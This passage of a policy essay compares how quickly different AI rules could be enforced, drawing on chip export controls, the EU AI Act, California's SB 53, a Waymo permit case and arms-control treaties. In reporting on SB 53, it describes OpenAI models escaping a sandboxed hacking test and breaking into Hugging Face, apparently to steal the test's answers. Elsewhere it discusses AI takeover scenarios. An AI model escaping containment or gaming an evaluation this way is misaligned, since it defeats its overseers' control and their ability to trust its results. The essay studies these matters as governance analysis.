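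The decade comes from the team's estimates. Its best guess is that AI research with a tenth of the compute goes six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. In a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the team wrote that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the same relationship, research would go about 14 times slower. The team's median estimate is that an all-out race would take about a year to get from automated coding to AI capable of taking over, so the covert project would need about 14 years, or 6 to 22 across the plausible range.

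One reader asked why a secret project would take more than ten years to do one year's work when Plan A makes nearly all AI research public. The team replied that leaks would give such a project ideas but not chips. Plan A deliberately makes progress by increasing computing power and restricts new algorithms, so those ideas would be of limited use to a project with few chips.

This is the weakest part of the estimate, because someone could discover a method that needs far less compute. Another reader argued that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100, so 1.5 million chips would already have plenty of computing power for superintelligence. The team replied that people have long tried and failed to build brain-like AI, which suggests it is hard. That is a reasonable guess about a rare event, but inspectors can't check it.

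The team estimates about a 10 percent chance that a covert project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then. By these estimates, an open collapse is about five times as likely as successful cheating. A breakout time that assumes the violator has to hide is of little use for estimating how quickly one could get ahead after a collapse.

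### When the agreement itself breaks down

If Plan A collapsed, governments could immediately use the chips they had lawfully accumulated, which the research group Forethought compares to dry tinder. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought estimates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040, while software stayed largely frozen.

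Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's rough figure that ten times as much compute speeds up an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) about fivefold. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. By the same figure, a covert project with a thirtieth of the compute would need over a decade, while an open project with 10,000 times the compute after a breakdown would need hours.

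Banned algorithms would add to this. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and an international body bans those it judges too dangerous to use. A government that left the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once. More countries and companies would also own enough chips to try to get ahead, and a government that feared one of them might try would be tempted to do so first.

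Forethought does not conclude that Plan A is a mistake. If an uncontrolled race was already almost certain to end in disaster, speeding it up would add little harm. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the plan could create one. Forethought leans towards the reverse design, which would ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. It thinks the main drawback is that adding compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable, because developers can then use large models whose reasoning people can read. Better software, unlike better hardware, also leaks to covert projects. Judged on breakout time alone, the reverse design would give governments more time against an open violator but less protection against a secret one.

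The AI Futures Project concedes part of this. Among its topics for further research, it suggests a version of Plan A that limits AI mainly by limiting compute, which it says would be more enforceable than its own version.

### Dismantling the supply chain

Krueger's ban on the chip supply chain would go further, and its main advantage here is that he expects it to give governments years of warning. They would have far less if chips and existing models remained. For example, a cluster of 1,000 chips would reach MIRI's limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, in little more than a day.

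One reader of Plan A proposed that China, the United States and its allies destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the most advanced chip factories and the lithography machines those factories need, then disperse the teams so that their shared expertise is lost. Readers asked why governments with enough resolve to carry out Plan A wouldn't do something like this instead.

A member of the Plan A team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about chips that a government had hidden beforehand. A secret project with 100,000 chips is insignificant while everyone else has hundreds of millions, but after a general dismantling it might be the most powerful AI project on Earth. The team member imagined negotiators in 2040 still arguing over how to restart AI development, while a covert project that had improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold was a few years from automating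 AI research.

In theory, 100,000 chips running without interruption for five years would do about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for 16 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Destroying the chip factories would give no warning time against a violator with that many chips, because it would already have the chips it needs.

The reader who had proposed dismantling gave several reasons to worry less. AI chips mostly fail after about five years of heavy use, and the project would have no way to buy more. Spies would probably uncover it, and governments that had blown up their own factories would be willing to bomb it. Even a very capable AI would have to build robots and weapons, which outsiders would notice. Under Plan A, by contrast, an AI could try to seize data centres and robot factories that already existed. Another participant answered that governments that think AI is dangerous will agree on a stricter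 limit, but each will still be tempted to break it to gain an advantage.

Both sides are partly right, because they have different violators in mind. Dismantling gives years of warning if a government decides to cheat afterwards, but much less if it hid chips in advance. Even then, the enforcers' position improves over time, because the hidden chips wear out and inspectors can keep searching, whereas under Gan's pause the violator's resources grow every month. Better algorithms would help the violator, though, so a dismantling treaty would still have to address research.

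### Deterrence by sabotage

When the breakout time is short, governments could try to respond faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, a country that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on its data centres.

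This could work without a treaty, and rivals would have chosen and prepared a response before any crisis. Stopping a run on day 110 of 116 would deny the violator the finished model, so a rival could strike late. But the rival would still need to know that the project existed and decide that it was an aggressive bid for dominance. No measurement settles whether a project is such a bid, and a government that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide or disperse its training. Deterrence is strongest against a few enormous data centres and weakest against the smaller hidden sites that inspectors already find hardest to detect.

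Plan A builds a similar threat into its agreement and calls it mutually assured compute destruction. American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one country broke the deal, the other could withhold the messages and destroy the data centres.

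Forethought calls this a necessary part of Plan A and doubts that it would hold. Detecting a violation within a few days wouldn't be enough, because by 2040 the intelligence explosion might be over in that time. A violator could also continually copy its weights and algorithms out of the data centres, disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend the buildings.

The paper's greatest worry is that the other government wouldn't go through with destroying the violator's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking. Here it would discourage the innocent party from punishing the violator, who would respond in kind. China would have a further reason to hold back, because an exchange would cut its compute from about half of America's to about a tenth. The only chips left would be older ones that each country had stored out of the other's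 reach, and most of those would be America's.

To prevent a quick recovery, each government would have to destroy the other's chip factories and robot industry as well as its data centres. By then, chip factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying these industries.

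One fix it suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the delay, but also the chance to notice a false alarm. It would also conflict with the wish Trump and Xi expressed in November 2026 that a human be involved before any major military operation. Krueger says that even the months a new training run might take are uncomfortably short for settling a tense dispute between states. With only days or hours, governments would have to choose between acting on poor evidence and not acting at all.

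### How much time each option leaves

How quickly a violator could get ahead depends mainly on what it already has when it starts, which differs between the options. The times below are rough. For the two options that depend on training runs, they are based on an example with 100,000 chips and a danger that begins at 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Option | What a violator already has | What it still has to do | Approximate time |
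|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that dismantles chips and factories | Know-how, and any chips it hid earlier | Rebuild the supply chain | Years, but much less with hidden chips |
| Ban on large training runs | Chips and older models | Train a dangerous model | Four months |
| Cap just below the danger | Chips and a model close to the line | Continue training | 12 days |
| Licensing | Chips and approved models | Modify or misuse an approved model | Days, or less |
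| Use-based rules | A model of any capability | Use it | Seconds |

A ban that dismantles the supply chain therefore ranks first, followed by a training ban that leaves the chips in place. The four-month figure for the training ban holds only if governments also stop the stock of chips from growing and lower the limit as algorithms improve.

A cap ranks third because it lets developers get closer to dangerous capabilities, though a lower cap would give almost as much time as a ban. A cap in the style of Plan A may do better than third against secret violators, because other countries have powerful lawful AI and a small hidden project must advance much further to gain a decisive lead. A cap does far worse against a government that leaves the agreement, because that government can use its lawful chips and models to get ahead.

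Licensing ranks fourth, since an authority may approve models more capable than any cap would allow. A government licensing its own companies can partly make up for this by ordering a data centre to shut down the same day. A shutdown is no remedy once a company has published a model's weights, because others can copy them within hours.

Use-based rules do worst on this measure, because a violator can commit the forbidden act immediately. This hardly matters for most uses. A bank that unlawfully rejects a loan gains little from acting quickly, and a court can order it to pay compensation a year later. But a state that promised to keep humans in charge of its weapons could break that promise in the middle of a battle, and someone with a model capable of designing a pathogen could design one before anyone had reason to investigate.

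## What has enforcing AI rules shown so far?

Governments have been enforcing some AI rules for up to four years, and these rules are similar enough to the four options to test the arguments made so far. American export controls limit chips, which can be counted. The EU AI Act combines bans, duties that apply from a compute threshold, and rules on use. California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage risk, which is similar to licensing but less strict, and California also issues permits for driverless cars.

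### Chips designed to fit under the line

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, for sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handled. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second was a data exchange rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second, included because large training runs depend on those connections.

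Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar variant of the H100. Its performance score of about 15,800 was more than three times the limit, but its slower connections made it legal to sell. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

The department closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the test for connections and added a limit on the score per square millimetre of chip, to stop companies getting around the rule by combining smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400, and 2.9 per square millimetre, just under another threshold of 3.2. The H20 was much slower than the H100 for training, but its memory was faster, which suits running finished models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that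 it needed a licence for the H20 too.

The chip rule set a clear limit, so enforcing it took very little judgment. But Nvidia could redesign a chip within months to stay under the limit, while officials took a year or more to revise the rule. Unlike the airline pilots in Diver's example, who can't change their age, a chip company can choose how fast its chips are. A cap on training compute would face the same problem, since developers also choose how to train.

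The government then loosened its limits. In the summer of 2025 it let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which scores over six times as high as the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent share. These were policy changes, not enforcement failures, and a vaguer rule could have been changed just as easily.

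### How many chips got through

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the lowest figure is over 80 times the roughly 120 H100s that could break MIRI's proposed training ban in 100 days. If 140,000 chips were as fast as H100s and in one place, they could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 83 days. Smugglers sell to many buyers, so probably no single project had them all, but a government that could collect them would have a sizeable hidden cluster.

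Chips can be counted, and Nvidia knows how many it sells, but two researchers who studied smuggling closely could not estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten. A chip can leave the United States legally for a buyer in Southeast Asia and then be resold, and the seller's records end at the first sale.

Prosecutors have won some cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, under 4 percent of CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled to China in 2024 alone. The same day, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

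In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over the diversion of servers to China. The case involved about $2.5 billion of sales to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants set out dummy servers to fool auditors who came to check that the real ones were still there. If the allegation is right, treaty inspectors who only counted chips could be fooled the same way. They would have to test the hardware or read its serial numbers.

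Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

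If Huang is right about Nvidia, the most closely watched company in the supply chain can obey the law while large numbers of its chips reach forbidden buyers. Lawmakers also worry about remote access (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A Chinese company can use the chips by renting computing power in Malaysia, without any chip entering China.

None of this means the controls have failed. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or under 6 percent, and China would presumably have bought many more in an open market. But nobody knows how much of the shortfall comes from enforcement. Grunewald and Fist also point out that the Commerce Department had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Because there were so few inspectors, the leaks are weak evidence about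 how well a properly funded system could track chips.

### Three kinds of rule in one European law

The EU AI Act's strictest rules are the prohibitions in Article 5, which forbid, among other things, some kinds of social scoring, most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. The first bans took effect in February 2025. The text is short, but applying it requires deciding what counts as manipulation and how much harm is significant, and the European Commission published roughly 140 pages of guidelines to explain the bans.

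The second set of rules applies to developers of general-purpose models. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its developer has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, but can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold. Classification therefore depends on judgment as well as training compute, and the threshold determines whether the developer or the Commission has to argue first.

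*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites Epoch AI's estimates that, as of May 2026, three models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen more with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore cover about six times as many models as a threshold of 10²⁶.

High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, make up the third set. The bans carry the largest fines, according to *EU AI Act Fines*, Bureau of AI's guide for compliance officers. In each row of this table, the limit is the higher amount.

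| Part of the Act | Position in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | In force since February 2025, with new bans from December 2, 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

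The new bans cover AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stand-alone systems had been due to comply in August 2026, and systems built into regulated products a year later. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed were late and that many countries had not appointed supervisors. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement would be.

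This delay fits the earlier argument about what enforcers must watch. A use-based rule needs supervisors in every country and standards for every kind of use, and Europe couldn't prepare them in time. The model rules need only one office to oversee a short list of companies, and they began on schedule. But some of the delay was a choice, because governments could have appointed their supervisors sooner, or the Commission could have kept the original date and enforced the rules badly.

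Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These first steps came quickly, but requesting documents is the easy part of enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

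### Disclosure laws meet their first incident

California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

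For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but only $1 million per violation under SB 53. If skipping a safety assessment saved the company $5 million, it could pay the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation and still save money, unless the publicity drove customers away.

The law soon faced an awkward case. In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with their usual safety filters off, in a computer environment with no direct internet connection. The models found an unknown flaw, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion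 before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. Under the law, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. A catastrophic risk counts only if it has caused harm. KQED reports that the law also excludes incidents during safety evaluations like OpenAI's. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the state's emergency services office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

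This gap came from the drafting. Legislators narrowed some categories of incident in an earlier version of the bill to those that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped compulsory outside audits. The hack shows that a law's definitions can prevent enforcers from applying it even when they are ready to. Disclosure laws don't have to miss such events, because reporting rules can cover near misses, as aviation rules do.

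Without audits, outsiders could investigate only as far as OpenAI allowed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the hack, but OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

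The more promising test of SB 53 concerns OpenAI's documentation. In its published framework, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no tiers in the documents OpenAI published for three models, the last being GPT-6 Astra (Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied, and that a separate framework remained the basis of its safety work.

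Here a small organisation could build a case from public documents, without access to a data centre or proof that any model was dangerous. SB 53 replaces the difficult question of whether a company is careful enough with the easier one of whether it did what it promised. But the company writes its own promises, so a developer that has faced an accusation like this has a good reason to promise less next year.

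California's attorney general did pursue OpenAI over the hack. The office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November the state sued, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance, as Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. Deception and nuisance are old legal ideas that don't depend on a compute threshold or on SB 53's definition of an incident. These broad standards let the state act where the precise reporting rule didn't, though a court has yet to decide whether OpenAI violated them.

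*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's main purpose as producing evidence for later policies. It may therefore be unfair to judge the law by how far it restrains companies. But the Hugging Face case was a disappointment even as a test of whether the law produces evidence, since the public learned of the case from the companies.

New York's RAISE Act provides no evidence yet because it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and their amendments brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike California,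 New York still gives a financial regulator the power to write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will also have to file a statement identifying their owners or pay $1,000 a day (Digital Policy Alert). A year without filing would cost $365,000, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford.

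### Six days to restrict a permit

On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

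California's DMV restricted Waymo's permits to keep its cars off freeways but did not withdraw them, so the cars could keep working on city streets (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the order didn't apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

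"Imminent hazard" is as vague as many of the phrases that make AI rules hard to enforce, and Waymo had grounds to dispute it. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, and Fortune reported in November that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles had found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. In a damages suit, the two sides could argue for years over whether such a car is a hazard. The DMV didn't have to settle that question first, because Waymo needed a permit to drive on the freeway. Waymo therefore lost the income from freeway rides during the dispute.

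Six days slightly overstates how quickly the DMV acted, since the agency cited recurring incursions and said that earlier corrective steps had not worked. Waymo had already halted freeway rides once in 2026. In the other well-known California case, the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, a Waymo rival, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. This regulator therefore seems ordinarily able to respond within days or weeks.

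### What made the difference

| Case | How the problem came to light | What enforcers had to establish | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas chip smuggling | Federal investigation | Illegal exports hidden behind false paperwork | 14 months from the first shipments to the announcement |
| OpenAI's hack, in California | The victim and OpenAI disclosed it | Deception or a public nuisance | About four months from disclosure to a lawsuit |
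| EU duties on large models | Mostly what developers disclose | A breach of broadly worded duties | Three weeks from gaining powers to the first questions |
| Waymo on freeways | Visible incidents on public roads | An imminent hazard | Six days from the construction-zone incident |

California is the most useful comparison because it dealt with both Waymo and OpenAI in the same autumn. The attorney general has far more lawyers than the DMV has experts on driverless cars, and investigated a more alarming event, but took four months to reach court. Much of the difference seems to come from the type of rule, since the DMV could change a permit on its own authority, while the attorney general has to persuade a judge. If California had required a licence to run hacking tests on frontier models, an official could have suspended that licence in July.

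The harms also differed in ways that a licence would not change. Other drivers could see the cars, and one order to one company could take them all off the road. Nobody outside OpenAI could see its test, and Hugging Face could see only the attack. If the models had copied their weights to outside computers, suspending OpenAI's licence would not have retrieved the copies. A licence lets enforcers respond faster to a problem they know about, but it doesn't help them discover a hidden one.

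Some other differences come from resources and will. Having one officer for Southeast Asia is a budget decision, as is having a 36-person evaluation unit. The United States has also shown it can use export controls quickly against a known company. On June 12, 2026, it issued a directive that blocked non-citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Finding thousands of chips held by unknown middlemen is a different task, even with the same legal powers.

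These speeds are not encouraging when compared with the breakout times for AI. A violator with 100,000 chips needs about four months to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, or 12 days if it starts from a lawful model just below the limit. California's lawsuit would have come at about the end of the longer run, and the Texas announcement long after it. Only the Waymo order would have come in time for both runs. But the lawsuit and the prosecution were meant to punish, and a state that discovered a forbidden training run would presumably ask a court for an emergency order instead.

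The record is also too short to support much more than this. The chip controls are four years old, SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and the Commission has had its powers over models for four months. Europe's high-risk rules and New York's law have no enforcement record. The known cases are a biased sample, because uncaught smugglers appear only in estimates and developers that hid incidents don't appear anywhere.

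None of these enforcers has faced the violator Krueger worries about, a government that thinks cheating could win it a decisive advantage. Waymo wants to drive on freeways again and OpenAI wants to keep selling in California, so both have reasons to cooperate that a rival state would lack. The chip controls are the closest case, since China wants the chips badly enough to pay smugglers' prices. Of these rules, they have the clearest limits and the largest known evasion.

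## Were total weapons bans easier to verify than limits?

For more than a century, rival governments have signed treaties that ban a weapon or cap how many each side may have, and this history gives some support to people who favour simple AI rules. A single forbidden weapon proves a violation of a total ban, whereas inspectors enforcing a limit have to count the weapons and show that there are too many. This makes a ban easier to verify only if inspectors can find and recognise the weapon.

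### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union began with limits, freezing the number of their long-range missile launchers in 1972 after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Neither admitted inspectors, so each counted the other's silos from satellites. Similar talks had failed in 1964, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits the later success to better satellites.

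Satellite images can show missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so the SALT negotiators assigned every missile of a type the same number of warheads, based on flight tests. Dewey (1987) reports in *The Verification Issue* that the Soviet SS-18 counted as carrying ten warheads, although many American intelligence experts thought it carried at least 14. The Soviet Union had 308 of these missiles, so the two figures differ by over 1,200 warheads.

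Dewey wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that distrusted Soviet promises, while negotiators were finishing a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had until recently wanted each side to keep 100 warheads, which for the Soviets meant 33 three-warhead SS-20 missiles. Dewey expected such a limit to cause arguments about whether a spotted missile was one of the permitted 33 or an illegal extra, whereas under a ban a single missile would prove a violation.

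A ban also makes the starting number less important. Dewey imagined that the West believed the Soviet Union had 440 SS-20 launchers when it really had 800. If both sides agreed to cut their launchers by half, the West would expect 220 to remain, but there would be 400. If they agreed on zero, any launcher that turned up later would be illegal, whatever the original total.

Gottemoeller (2007) agrees in *Looking Back* that a total ban made the intermediate-range treaty easier to verify. She later negotiated New START, which set limits instead. Two political scientists, Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz, made the same point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). But a ban doesn't make a missile easier to find. The SS-20 was 17 metres long and travelled by road, so the Soviets could hide it in a tunnel or a medium-sized building. In 1986 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff could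 not locate 36 of the launchers. Dewey doubted that the United States could verify even a ban with confidence.

### Checking a missile ban

In December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing to give up all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet (Bohlen, Burns et al., 2012, *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*).

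Verification was far more intrusive than under SALT. The two governments exchanged lists of missiles and bases, and inspectors checked the lists on site, watched the missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits afterwards. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently at the gates of one factory in the other country (Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah).

The first stage of the banned SS-20 was practically identical to the first stage of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and the Votkinsk plant made both. Soviet negotiators disclosed this only in the final weeks of the talks. Bohlen and colleagues think it would have prevented the treaty if the two sides hadn't found a way to tell the missiles apart. Coe and Vaynman describe the solution, a sensor at the plant's gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing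 the design of the permitted ones. Inspectors had to keep examining lawful missiles for years to enforce the ban.

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) is a fairer comparison for the INF ban than SALT I. The SALT I limit needed no inspectors and the INF ban needed many, but SALT I covered silos, which stay where they are. START, like the INF ban, had to deal with mobile missiles. It was a limit, and according to Gottemoeller its verification protocol ran to 500 pages.

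The INF ban nevertheless missed some weapons at the start. In 1990, the collapse of communist rule in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria revealed that they had dozens of Soviet-made SS-23s, a type the treaty banned, which inspectors had not found. The Soviet Union said it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty.

### A ban with a number in it

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia probably began developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

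The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, to any distance. According to American intelligence, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

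The United States noticed worrying activity as early as 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and announced in July 2014 that Russia had broken the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia had finished flight-testing the missile by 2015 and reportedly began deploying it in December 2016. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August, five years after the American finding.

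One missile didn't settle the matter, although Dewey had expected it to. Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published its name in late 2017, then admitted having it but said it flew less than 480 km. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away, arguing that a canister can't show how far a missile flies. Because the ban applied to missiles with ranges above 500 km, it still depended on a threshold, and the dispute shifted to whether this missile exceeded it.

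Blair and Schwartz argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Russia could deny the violation more easily because no inspectors were there to see it and Washington kept its evidence vague. That is plausible, although inspectors who saw the missile would still have had to establish its range. The five-year delay also had other causes. American officials hoped to bring Russia back into compliance, and in 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis judged that the missile gave Russia no significant military advantage.

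They also argue that the ban made cheating more tempting. China was free to build such missiles and NATO had moved closer to Russia's borders, so both Russia and the United States had reasons to want a few. A limit that allowed a few might have lasted longer.

New START, a 2010 treaty that capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, had the opposite weakness. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Without inspections, the State Department could later say only that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Nobody could prove a violation, but a few warheads above 1,550 would hardly have mattered. The treaty expired in February 2026.

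### Nuclear tests

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

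The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Other countries could detect the banned explosions from abroad, partly by their fallout, so the partial ban was easier to verify than a total ban would have been.

In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. They no longer had to find small explosions, but they now had to measure large ones. Dewey reports that American estimates of Soviet tests were accurate only to within a factor of two. A reading of 200 kilotons could have come from a legal test of 100 or an illegal one of 400. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the Soviet test site carries shock waves better than the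 rock in Nevada, which makes explosions look larger. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two sides agreed that observers could measure large tests on site.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, so nobody has to measure a yield to within a few kilotons to establish a violation. Seismology had also improved by then. North Korea's first test, in 2006, released less than a kiloton, and monitoring stations around the world recorded it.

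Even a total ban on nuclear tests leaves room for dispute over very small explosions. The United States has accused Russia of experiments that release a tiny nuclear yield, which Russia denies. Distant seismic stations can't settle the question, and the treaty's on-site inspections are unavailable because it has still not entered into force. But a dispute over experiments too small to record is less serious than one over whether a test was 150 or 300 kilotons. Nuclear testing is the best example of a ban being easier to verify than a limit, provided that instruments can detect the explosion.

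### Two total bans, one with inspectors

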